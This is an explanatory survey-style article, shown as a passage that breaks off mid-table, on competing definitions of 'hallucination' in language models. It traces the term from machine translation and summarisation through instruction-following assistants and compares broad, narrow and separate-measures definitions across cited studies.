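# Should "hallucination" mean any output that fails the user's request?

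## What hallucination has meant in language models

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In ordinary use and most technical use, a model "hallucinates" when it produces fluent text that is false or unsupported, such as an invented court case or quotation. Some researchers also apply the word to an answer that leaves out, misreads or ignores part of the user's request, even if every sentence in it is true.

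There are three positions on how broadly to define "hallucination". Under the broad definition, a hallucination is any output that fails to give the user what they asked for, even if it says nothing false. Under the narrow definition, it is an output that makes a false or unsupported claim, though versions of this definition differ on what to check the claim against. On the separate-measures view, the name matters less than scoring false claims, omissions and other unmet requests separately.

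No authority has settled what "hallucination" means. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched fourteen databases for work published between 2013 and October 2023 and found 333 records that defined the term, with either an original or a borrowed definition. They concluded that no consistent definition existed. They also report an objection from psychiatry that the word is a poor metaphor, because these systems perceive nothing and the label adds to the stigma of schizophrenia.

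Much of the confusion over "hallucination" arose as the word spread from one task to another, because researchers on each task had their own idea of what a good output has to agree with.

### Translation

"Hallucination" was at first close to a term of praise in artificial intelligence. Around 2000, computer vision researchers used it for software that sharpens a blurred image by inventing plausible pixels. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that this invention was the whole benefit. For text, the word took hold in machine translation, where it meant a failure.

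Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English systems on one type of text each (law, medicine, software, the Koran, film subtitles) and tested them on the others. Given the German for "Look around you", a line from the subtitles, the neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls" and the one trained on software produced "Switches to paused." An older statistical system, trained on medical text, produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously broken, while the neural outputs look fine. Koehn and Knowles worried that "hallucinated content" of this sort would mislead people who used machine translation to get the gist of a text.

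A year later, *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) made the word a technical term for translations "completely untethered from the source material". *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) described hallucinations more plainly as translations that are fluent but unrelated to the source.

One way to find hallucinations in machine translation is to change the input slightly. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) take a sentence that the system translates tolerably, put one common word in front of it and translate it again. They count the new translation as a hallucination if it shares almost no wording with the old one (an overlap score below 0.01). Other hallucinations occur without any change to the input. One of their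 systems translated a German sentence about how rigorous controls need to be as "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by remarks on the privilege of fighting.

The output about blood moving the wheel of history was called a hallucination because it did not translate the source sentence. Whether it was true played no part in that judgment. This early usage is closer to the broad definition than one might expect, since the system's only task was to translate and the output failed at it. But a translation system takes no instructions, so being unfaithful to the source is nearly the same as failing the task. The early papers therefore did not need to specify which one "hallucination" meant.

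Translation researchers also reserved the word for extreme cases. Raunak and colleagues place hallucinations at the far end of a spectrum of translation errors, beyond everyday faults such as skipped words and garbled names. But the boundary was unclear. They note that the 2018 work had also discussed two milder failures as hallucinations, translations that are too short and outputs that simply copy the source, and they exclude both from their own categories. Copying a German sentence instead of translating it introduces no false claim, and whether to call that a hallucination is very nearly the question that researchers now argue about for chat assistants.

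### Summarisation

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied a finer test to summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They counted a summary as hallucinated if it had any span of words that the input document did not support. Their test allowed paraphrase and anything a reader could infer from the document.

They divide the unsupported spans by where the material comes from, a division that has since become standard. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. Ji and colleagues illustrate both with one article, which reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready by the end of the year. A summary that dates the Ebola approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary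 that says China has already started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the article does not mention China.

China may well have started trials. An extrinsic hallucination can be true, and the best example in Maynez and colleagues comes from summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election. One model's summary correctly called it the 2016 election, and so did the summary written by the BBC's journalist. Under the definition, the year is a hallucination in both summaries.

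The field needs two words for accuracy because of cases like this. Faithfulness is agreement with the source or context supplied to the model, and factuality is agreement with facts about the world. A summary that repeats a misprint from its article is faithful but not factual, while "2016" is correct but unfaithful to its source. Ji and colleagues give "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" as the standard definition of hallucination and treat faithfulness as its opposite, so the date counts as a hallucination even though it is correct.

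Maynez and colleagues argued that additions from background knowledge are acceptable when they are correct and improve the summary, but their data gave reasons for caution. Three annotators read each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and the original journalists. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. For those systems, lack of support in the article was a good proxy for falsehood. I don't expect this to hold equally well for every later model, since the systems that started from broad pretraining already produced the largest share of true additions.

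The annotators were strictly told to mark only hallucinations and not to confuse them with the quality of the summary, so a summary that left out the main point of its article could still be marked as free of hallucinations. Practice varied in related work on systems that turn structured data into sentences. Ji and colleagues describe one measure, the slot error rate, that adds the missing items to the superfluous ones and divides by the total, combining both faults in a single number. They also describe a method that checks whether the text follows from the data, which catches hallucinations, and whether the data follow from the text, which catches omissions.

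### Open questions

When a model has no source document to be faithful to, a hallucination is an answer that conflicts with the facts. This is what most people now mean by the word. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the word in both senses. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when the model is told to use only the information in a given text and makes up something extra. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made without reference to a given text. In OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones.

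The same output can be a hallucination under one of the two standards but not the other. Suppose a user gives a model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues observe that a summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while a researcher on open question answering might not, because it is true.

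OpenAI's closed-domain definition also depends on the user's instructions. Adding a fact that isn't in an article is a fault if the user told the model to stick to the article, but the same fact may be what the user wanted if they asked for the article to be explained with some background.

### Assistants that take instructions

Early translation and summarisation systems had their task built in. A chat assistant gets its task from the user's instruction, in the same prompt as any source text, so its output can also conflict with that instruction.

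The change came from training models to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed that predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks. To close the gap, they had contractors write example answers and rank the outputs of several models. They then trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward for further training, which produced InstructGPT.

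"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" aims for a model that acts on the user's intentions, both explicit ones, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful. By that standard, a made-up fact and an ignored instruction both fail to give users what they want, which is the reasoning behind defining hallucination as any output that fails the user's request. But the paper itself uses "hallucination" more narrowly. It lists making up facts and not following instructions as separate faults, and the hallucination rate it reports, 21% for InstructGPT against 41% for GPT-3, covers only tasks where the output should add no information to the supplied text.

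Summarisation, question answering from a supplied text and extraction together made up only 8.7% of the sample of customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by type. Open question answering made up 12.4%. The largest group, at 45.6%, was "generation", which includes requests to write a story or draft a text. These requests often involve no source to be faithful to and no fact to get right, so the output has to be judged mainly by whether it follows the instruction.

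*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extended faithfulness to cover the user's instructions as well as the user's text, because assistants are built around users' instructions. Later taxonomies such as *HAD* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) do the same. In the survey's example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model instead answers, in English, that the capital of France is Paris.

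### False statements and unmet requests

That reply is true but is not what the user asked for. Whether an output contains false statements is a separate question from whether it meets the request, so there are four possible cases.

| | Request met | Request not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing false** | A correct, complete answer | A true answer in English when the user wanted a Spanish translation |
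| **False statements** | A piece of fiction that the user asked for | An invented summary of an article that the user never attached |

The broad definition counts everything in the right-hand column as hallucination, including both the English answer and the invented summary. Under the narrow definition, only the invented summary is a hallucination, and the English answer is some other kind of failure. Under the separate-measures view, the English answer passes on truth but fails on the request, and the invented summary fails on both.

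Nobody in this dispute wants to count fiction as hallucination, so the narrow definition has to be worded carefully to exclude it. One of the sample prompts in Ouyang and colleagues asks for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. Few sentences in such a story would be true of a real bear. Maynez and colleagues wrote, without disapproval, that open-ended generation "requires the model to hallucinate text". The narrow definition counts only false claims, meaning statements that the output presents as true and that the chosen source of truth contradicts. It excludes the story because the story does not present its sentences as true. If the model left out the seal, the broad definition would count the story as a hallucination, but the narrow one still would not.

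The invented summary is a hallucination under both definitions. It counts under the broad one because the user did not get a summary of their article, and under the narrow one because the output describes the contents of an article the model never had.

Real outputs do not always fit one category. The Murakami answer makes a false claim and also fails the request, because someone who asks who won a prize wants the actual winner. Most factual errors do both, so the broad definition covers most of what the narrow one covers. An answer that names Fosse correctly but gets his birthplace wrong is harder to classify. It contains a false claim, but whether it meets the request depends on whether a request for a fact is also a request that everything else in the answer be true. The "2016" summary is correct and does what a summary should, but a narrow definition that checks claims only against the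 article would still count it as a hallucination.

The sharpest disagreement is over outputs that fail the user's request without saying anything false, such as an answer in English when the user asked for another language. This large category includes a list of nine items when the user wanted ten, an essay that skips one of the three topics, and an accurate reply to a question the user did not quite ask. Read literally, the broad definition also counts "I don't know" and a reply that no article was attached as hallucinations.

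## The case for counting every unmet request

Researchers who use "hallucination" for outputs that say nothing false disagree about how many of those outputs to include. Most include ignored or misread instructions in a larger scheme that is mainly about facts. A few go further, and one survey defines the word to include any unacceptable answer.

### Ignored instructions as a type of hallucination

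Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into two kinds. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified. Faithfulness hallucinations conflict with the text the user supplied, with another part of the same output, or with the user's instructions. They call a conflict with the user's instructions "instruction inconsistency" and give the example of a model answering in English when asked for a Spanish translation.

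The survey also limits the category to unintentional departures from non-malicious instructions, because some departures "might serve safety guidelines". On this account, a model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent has not hallucinated, although the user did not get what they asked for. A refusal is harder to classify when the model mistook a harmless question for a dangerous one, since the instruction was innocent but the refusal was meant to serve safety. The category also fits awkwardly with the survey's own summary of hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content", because an answer can depart from the instructions and still be true, as "Paris is the capital of France" is.

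*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sorts hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established knowledge or cannot be verified by it, and a context-conflicting one contradicts the model's earlier output. An input-conflicting hallucination deviates from the user's input, which usually consists of an instruction and some material to work on. This category therefore includes both a summary that changes a man's name from Hill to Lucas and a reply that misreads what the user wanted done.

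In the 2025 journal version of their survey, Zhang and colleagues distinguish hallucination from several other problems. One is incompleteness, as when a model says that there are four steps to changing a flat tyre and then gives only two. Another is ambiguity, as when a model asked for the capital of France replies that it is the capital of a European country. A third is under-informativeness, as in "Sorry, I don't know". All of these leave the user without what they asked for. The scheme counts misreading a request as hallucination but excludes answering only half of it, and it isn't obvious where it would put a list of nine items when the user asked for ten.

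Later papers borrowed these categories, sometimes with looser wording. *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes input-conflicting hallucination as output that fails "to adequately address the specific input", which would arguably include half an answer. In the paper's example, a user asks how many times the letter "t" occurs in "Artificial Intelligence" and the model describes the subfields of AI. The paper also uses this exchange to illustrate ambiguous prompting, which makes the user partly responsible for the hallucination.

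Papers that adopt the wider category of hallucination often do not study it. *Drowzee* (2024) and *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) both list misunderstood instructions among the types of hallucination but look only for conflicts with fact. *Drowzee* justifies this focus on the grounds that factual errors can do more serious harm by misleading users. Zhang and colleagues observe the same preference across the field, offer a similar explanation for it, and devote most of their own survey to factual errors. Counting the papers that mention the wider category would therefore overstate how many researchers work with it.

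The wider reading also appears in official US guidance. The generative AI volume of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses the word "confabulation" and gives "hallucinations" as the colloquial equivalent. Its list of risks defines confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", but a fuller description a few pages later says that confabulations "also include generated outputs that diverge from the prompts or other input". That description doesn't require the output to be false, so an accurate essay in the wrong language would count.

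NIST probably did not mean to take a side. The same sentence also includes outputs that contradict the model's earlier statements, so the full description closely matches the three types in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*. When the agency discusses the harms of confabulation, it describes only people who believe false content, such as a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient because of a faulty summary of their records.

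### Intent hallucination

Hao, Yu and You (2025) focus on unmet requests in *Beyond Facts*. They coined "intent hallucination" for an answer that omits part of a query or misinterprets it, whether or not the answer is accurate. They present it as another kind of hallucination and leave the factual kind unchanged.

Their formal definition begins by breaking a query, q, into a set of constraints, C(q). Each constraint is a short statement of one requirement. A request for three European explorers, particularly from Spain, who have circumnavigated the globe contains a constraint about number, one about nationality, one about the voyage, and so on. Ideally the model's answer depends on those constraints and nothing else. In symbols, the probability of any given answer should be the same whether we condition on the query or on C(q):

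P(answer | q) = P(answer | C(q))

In practice, they argue, the model often behaves as if it had received a different set of constraints, written Ĉ(q), in which one is missing or has been replaced. The answer then comes from P(answer | Ĉ(q)), and the intent hallucination is the difference between that answer and the one the real constraints would have produced. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an article but attaches none, the altered set includes an article that does not exist.

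Hao and colleagues take their main example of omission from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Asked for the Spanish explorers, it included Ferdinand Magellan, with a note that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. They attribute this to the model dropping the constraint "particularly from Spain" when it answered.

That explanation is less certain than the observation, because the definition concerns what happens inside the model and an evaluator sees only the output. A model could process every constraint and still fail because it cannot name a third Spaniard. The remark about Portugal suggests something similar, since the output would have been unlikely to include an apology for Magellan's birthplace if the model had lost the constraint. Hao and colleagues report that outputs often include a warning that an answer may not fit the query, followed by that answer.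 In practice, "intent hallucination" therefore means an answer that leaves a constraint unmet, and the altered set is a hypothesis about why.

The definition is also stricter than it first appears, because C(q) includes "optional" constraints, which Hao and colleagues describe as desirable but not required. Taken literally, an answer that does everything the user needs but misses one optional constraint is an intent hallucination. Their scoring method is less strict because it weights constraints by importance, so an answer can partly fail.

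### Any answer outside the acceptable set

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer the widest definition in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey that tries to give hallucination a mathematical basis. For each query q, they assume a set F(q) of all the responses people would consider correct or acceptable, and they count any response outside that set as a hallucination. The set may have only one member if the question has one right answer, but it has many if the request is open-ended.

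A response can fall outside the set by being false, by contradicting itself, or by failing to satisfy an instruction, including one that is only implicit in the query. In one of the survey's examples, the question is when Joe Biden became president and whom he defeated. The reply that he took office on January 20, 2021 is true but answers only half of the question. Li and colleagues call it a hallucination, though a milder one than a reply that answers neither part.

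A definition of this form is only as clear as F(q), the set of acceptable responses, and the formula doesn't specify who decides what belongs in that set. Answering "I don't know" to a question that nobody can answer is a hallucination if the set contains only the right answer, but not if the set also includes "I don't know". Whether refusing a dangerous request is a hallucination also depends on the set, and Huang and colleagues had to exempt such refusals explicitly.

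The formula also has some odd results. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it compares responses as strings of characters, so a correct answer in unexpected words counts as a hallucination unless that exact wording is in the set. They leave it to other methods to determine whether two answers mean the same thing. They also introduce "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is true but the model reached it through bad reasoning or without support in its training data. Such an answer could easily be in F(q), which would make it a hallucination under the special definition but not under the general one.

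The survey does not use the formula throughout. Its introduction gives a working definition of hallucinations as "seemingly plausible but factually inaccurate or contextually disconnected responses", and the half-answer about Biden seems neither inaccurate nor disconnected. The formal version seems to be there mainly for the mathematics, because one can prove things about a set of acceptable answers. Li and colleagues use results from learning theory to argue that hallucination is unavoidable. But if every unacceptable answer is a hallucination, their conclusion means little more than that no model will answer every possible query acceptably, which few people would have doubted.

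Hardly anyone else defends a definition this wide. Maleki and colleagues compiled definitions from papers on law, health and education, and the typical ones are about falsehood. One from 2023 covers "all the pieces of misinformation generated", and another requires a model to fabricate information and support it with untraceable references. Their search ended too early to include *Beyond Facts* or *Loki's Dance of Illusions*. But even advocates of a broader definition mostly want to add a category of unmet requests to the existing ones, and some of the best-known advocates would exclude refusals, abstentions or incomplete answers.

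### Arguments for the broad view

One reason to count unmet requests is that a true answer to the wrong question can mislead people as badly as a false answer to the right one, because we normally assume that a reply addresses what we asked. Hao and colleagues asked models to judge how well a response answered a query, with reference to an article, and removed one of the three texts. Models often switched to judging how well the response summarised the article instead of pointing out that a text was missing. If a teacher pastes in a reading and a student's answer but forgets the exam question, the model may return a mark that is fair for a summary, and the teacher will record it as the mark for the answer.

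This argument does not cover every unmet request. Someone who asked for Spanish can see at once that the reply is in English, and a poem with eight words to a line instead of seven deceives nobody. The teacher's problem is that the switch is invisible, so a definition based on this argument would cover only misleading outputs, not every output that fails the request.

A supporter of the narrow definition can also reply that the misleading cases usually do contain a falsehood, which the output implies without stating. The best-known example of an answer that is "factually accurate" but hallucinated is not clearly accurate. It includes Magellan in a list of Spanish explorers who circumnavigated the globe, which implies that he was one. He was Portuguese by birth, as the model stated, and he did not complete the voyage. He died in the Philippines in 1521, and others brought the one surviving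 ship home. A checker that treated each entry on the list as a claim about the person named would have flagged his entry.

The argument from fact-checking is stronger. The usual automated method breaks an answer into separate claims and checks each one against a reliable source such as Wikipedia, without considering the query. Hao and colleagues compare two lists of explorers, only one of which is limited to Spaniards, and point out that this method would score them equally as long as the individual statements are true. For most models they tested, more than half of the flawed answers to factual questions passed a fact check.

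Hao and colleagues also claim that fact-checking becomes less effective as models get larger, but their figures suggest the opposite. A smaller share of flawed answers passed the check for GPT-4o than for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. By their definition of that figure, the check caught a larger share of GPT-4o's failures.

Even where fact-checking misses a failure, it doesn't follow that the failure is a hallucination. A developer could run a fact-checker and a separate test of whether the answer meets the request, and report the two results under different names. The best reply for the broad view is that people may misread those results. A buyer who sees that a product has a low "hallucination rate" may well conclude that its answers are reliable, and would be wrong if the rate didn't count answers to a different question from the one the user asked. How much weight this reply deserves depends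 on what readers take "hallucination rate" to mean, which is partly an empirical question.

Hao and colleagues also argue that these failures will matter more as requests grow longer. They say that people give more complicated queries to stronger models, which is plausible, but they provide no usage data to support it. If a model meets each requirement 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it will meet every requirement in about 86% of requests that have three and about 60% of requests that have ten. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so these figures illustrate only that the success rate falls as requirements are added. Hao and colleagues report such a decline on their benchmark, though not for every model and topic.

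The tested models date from 2024 and include no reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. We can therefore infer little from their failure rates about the systems people use now. The underlying point does not depend on those rates, because better factual recall alone does not stop a model from losing track of the eighth condition in a long request. This is again a reason to measure such failures, but it does not by itself settle whether to call them hallucinations.

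### What users call hallucination

If people who use assistants already call incomplete or irrelevant answers hallucinations, a narrow definition won't cover some of their complaints. The most direct evidence is from *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, in which Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students three open-ended questions in autumn 2025. One question asked for examples of hallucination the students had observed, and 58 gave a usable answer.

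The researchers split the answers to that question into 152 comments, of which 87 described what had gone wrong. The largest group, nearly a quarter of the 87, was about incorrect or non-existent sources, and the next largest was about invented information. Fourteen percent, or about a dozen comments, were about responses that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant. One student complained of "very generic responses that did not relate to the specific product". A separate group of comments was about models that misunderstood the prompt or did not stick to it, such as by ignoring an attached file. One comment, "I ask something and it gives another thing", clearly expresses the broad definition.

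The students' answers about how they recognise a hallucination show a similar pattern. Just over half of the useful comments described judging the response directly, without checking it elsewhere. In nearly a fifth of those, the sign was that the response was trivial, too long, too general or off the point.

This small study covered only students in one engineering programme, and its percentages are shares of comments, so students who commented more count more. One researcher coded all the comments and the other then marked whether he agreed, which he did for about 87% of those on types of hallucination. That is a weaker check than having two people code the comments independently. We also can't tell from a short comment whether the irrelevant answer was otherwise accurate. A student who writes that the model "doesn't provide the full answer" may have had a false answer in mind as well.

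App reviews contain many more complaints, but they are harder to interpret. Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, collected 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps written between 2022 and 2024. They used keywords to narrow these to about 20,000, and two of the researchers read and labelled 1,000 of them. Among the reports they judged to be about hallucination, 38% concerned factual errors, 15% invented information, and 25% "nonsensical or irrelevant output". In their example of the last category, a user asked a story generator for a science fiction plot and received a list of farm animals.

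The researchers applied the label "hallucination", and reviewers did not have to use the word, so this finding does not mean that a quarter of users call irrelevant answers hallucinations. The keywords that selected the reviews included "irrelevant", "off-topic" and "random answer", so the search was bound to find such complaints. The category also combines gibberish with coherent replies to the wrong question. Massenon and colleagues do show that people complain about irrelevant answers often enough for researchers who study hallucination to find them hard to leave out.

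Other surveys are even vaguer. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had personally come across hallucinations, and 58% of that group named poor content quality as the main way to spot them. Poor quality could mean that an answer was incomplete or irrelevant, but one participant explained that the answers were "inconsistent or simply wrong".

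Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, built a ten-item questionnaire on how reliable a model seems to its users. One of its five dimensions is responsiveness to guidance, meaning whether the user can correct the model with further instructions. The researchers chose that dimension themselves, so including it does not show that users regard an unresponsive model as a hallucinating one. The results from 193 participants are more suggestive. Scores on the five dimensions were positively correlated, at 0.42 to 0.72, which would be expected if people form a general impression of a model instead of judging its faults separately. The same pattern would appear if the models that got facts wrong were also worse at everything else.

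Müller, Steiger and colleagues also cite an audit of 103 research papers and a survey of 171 practitioners by Venkit and colleagues (2024), which found a gap between how researchers define hallucination and how the people affected experience it. The student comments show the same gap, which the broad definition would only partly close. The students also counted flattery, going round in circles when corrected, and overconfidence as hallucination. A definition that matched users' own use of the word would have to include these behaviours even when the final answer was true and did what the user asked.

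## The case for counting only false claims

If "hallucination" covers flattery, vague answers and invented court cases, someone who hears that a model hallucinated learns little about what went wrong. Weng (2024), in *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs*, noted that people had "somewhat generalized" the word to cover a model's mistakes. She narrowed it again to fabricated output that neither the supplied context nor world knowledge supports. Mike Caulfield, who writes about digital literacy, objected to the broad use in a 2025 post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. He argued that the word originally described something odd and specific, a model making claims with no basis in any known source, and that it became worthless when people began to apply it to "any error or imperfect summary".

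This argument is about usefulness, so it works only if the narrow definition is clear. But recent attempts to define it precisely conflict, sometimes over ordinary answers.

### At least one false claim

Liu and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false, and they want anyone who uses the word to specify what makes a claim false. This requires three choices. The first is the reference world, which determines what is true for the task and could be a source document, a database or the current state of a web page. The second is the view, the part of that world available to the model. The third is the conflict policy, which determines which source takes precedence when two conflict.

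For an input x and an output y, the definition is:

y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for some claim c in C(y)

C(y) is the set of separate factual claims a user can observe in the output. T marks each claim as true, false or unknown, given the reference world and the conflict policy.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a model summarizing an invented news article about a company's quarterly earnings. In the article, TechCorp reports revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and its chief executive blames supply chain disruption. In the model's summary, TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and the chief executive praised its strong performance despite supply chain challenges. The article is the reference world, the model can see all of it, and no outside knowledge may override it. The revenue figure is therefore true, and the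 claim about beating expectations is false. Liu and colleagues also mark the praise as false, because the chief executive was explaining a shortfall, though either false claim alone would make the summary a hallucination.

The summary also leaves out the fall in the share price, but that doesn't affect the verdict. A summary that gave only the revenue figure would contain no hallucination, although it would miss the main news in the article.

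Stating the conflict policy resolves some old disputes. The reply that Sherlock Holmes has no real address is a hallucination only if the supplied text prevails over the real world. Additions that the source neither supports nor contradicts are harder to classify. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks about Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, and the model gives it a population of two million. Liu and colleagues mark that claim as unknown, so on its own it would not make the answer a hallucination. The correct but unsupported "2016" in the summary about Zac Goldsmith might be unknown too. But the earnings example includes a rule that the article is a complete account of events. Taken literally, that rule makes anything missing from an article false, even a correct date.

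Liu and colleagues deliberately exclude ignored instructions from hallucination. They distinguish three kinds of error in software agents, which carry out actions as well as write text. An agent hallucinates if it is wrong about the state of its environment. If it has the facts right, choosing a bad action is a planning error and ignoring the goal is an instruction-following error. By the same reasoning, a model that answers "Paris" in English when the user wanted a Spanish translation has made an instruction-following error.

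People who would count only false claims as hallucinations want to keep them apart from other errors because different errors should need different repairs. A model that lacks a fact may do better with more documents, but a model that ignores its goal already had the goal in its prompt. This argument is plausible, but it is partly a claim about what causes the errors, which needs its own evidence.

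The explanation also refers to what the model believes, while the formal definition covers only what it writes, and the two can differ. Liu and colleagues say that their definition excludes errors that arise because training rewarded a model for sounding confident, but elsewhere they say that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. Someone who sees only a false claim cannot tell whether the model had the facts wrong or merely overstated them, and the formal definition counts the claim as a hallucination either way.

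By itself, the appeal to belief would count some unmet requests as hallucinations. The reference world includes the history of the interaction, including the user's instruction, so a model that misreads the instruction is wrong about part of that world. The definition excludes the misreading only because it requires the output to contain a false claim that the user can observe.

### Confident errors

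*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, and counts a response as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty. Under this definition, neither "I don't know" nor a wrong answer that begins "I am not sure but maybe" is a hallucination.

People who favor counting only false claims argue mainly that a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. They also point out that older definitions often required a hallucination to be plausible, but this requirement no longer excludes much because nearly everything a current model writes is fluent.

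Other researchers connect hallucination with misplaced confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, states that "not all errors are hallucinations". According to Liu and colleagues, the paper argues that some errors are inevitable in early training and become hallucinations because later training marks answers only as right or wrong, which gives a model no reason to admit ignorance. Liu and colleagues agree that admitting uncertainty can prevent false claims, but reply that it may still leave the task undone. For example, an agent unaware of a button on a web page might say it is unsure how to proceed.

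To apply their definition, Kim and colleagues ask a model each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and several settings for how the model picks its words. If the model fails on the original question but answers another version correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion. If it never answers correctly and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. They count both as hallucinations. If the model never answers correctly but expresses doubt at least once, they put the question in a separate category for expressed uncertainty.

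These rules do not quite match the definition. Suppose a model gives a confident wrong answer to the original question, says "I don't know" to one paraphrase and never answers correctly. This counts as expressed uncertainty under the rules, although a user who asked only the original question would have seen no doubt. Suppose instead that the model says "I don't know" to the original question and gets a paraphrase right. That counts as a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination.

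The choice of test prompts can greatly change how failed questions are classified. In tests on two small open models, expressed uncertainty accounted for 2% of failed questions when no prompt invited the model to admit ignorance. When Kim and colleagues added a prompt that did, the share rose to 32%. They left the original prompts unchanged, so many of these questions changed category because of how the model responded to the added one.

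This definition also leaves open what counts as a mistake, so it doesn't clearly exclude unmet requests. Kim and colleagues allow that a response can be incorrect relative to an instruction, a source or the facts. An English reply to someone who wanted Spanish would be a confident error if the model expressed no doubt. Their experiments use only factual questions with short answers, and they count a response as correct only if it matches the reference answer, so a true reply to a different question would count as a hallucination.

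### Conflict with the training data

A third definition separates hallucination from falsehood. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input. They treat the truth of the output as a question of factuality, which they think needs its own benchmarks.

The paper illustrates the difference between falsehood and hallucination with two examples about the Olympics. In one, a user in late 2024 asks a model whose training data end in September 2023 about the latest Summer Olympics, and the model describes the Tokyo games of 2021. The answer is false, because Paris held the games that summer, but the paper does not count it as a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned. In the other, the user supplies a document in which the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they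 took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the input.

Bang and colleagues argue that checking for hallucination requires only the material the model had access to, whereas checking for factuality requires an outside authority, which may be hard to define and sometimes controversial. The two problems also have different remedies. Training a model to decline when unsure prevents hallucinations without teaching it any facts, while connecting it to a search engine can supply facts it never learned. Bang and colleagues therefore object to the surveys by Huang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, which count conflicts with world knowledge as hallucinations.

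Weng also says that output should be grounded in the training data, but she treats those data as a proxy for world knowledge. In practice, she checks whether the output is true, which removes the distinction Bang and colleagues want to draw.

Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Training data include large amounts of web text, which supports many falsehoods. A model that repeats a conspiracy theory it learned there has not hallucinated by this definition, though most users would say it had.

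The definition is also hard to apply, because an outside evaluator usually cannot search a model's training data. For one of their tests, Bang and colleagues generate 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, assuming that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia. They count refusals separately and treat all other incorrect or unverifiable answers as hallucinations. An answer that contradicts Wikipedia but repeats another page in the training data would therefore count as a hallucination on this test, though not under the definition. This makes the test close to an ordinary fact check against Wikipedia. Another test fits the definition better because it asks about things that the researchers or a model made up, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, so no training data could support a description of them.

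The Mars example also complicates the contrast with the broad definition. It is the paper's clearest case of a hallucination whose content is true, but it is also an unmet request, because the user asked what the document said and the model answered a different question.

### The same outputs under each definition

Whether an output counts as a hallucination can depend on whether one is judging the model or the whole system. In December 2024, Google's AI summary announced a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, with a release date, based on a fan fiction wiki. Willison called this a hallucination, and some readers objected that the model had only summarised the pages it was given. He conceded that the model had not hallucinated in the classic sense but maintained that Google's system as a whole had, because it was making untrue statements about the world.

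The table applies each definition to this case and three others.

| Output | Liu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently naming Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games | Hallucination, if the reference world is up to date | Hallucination | Not a hallucination, if the training data end before the Paris games |
| "I'm not sure, but maybe Haruki Murakami", when Jon Fosse won | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Unclear |
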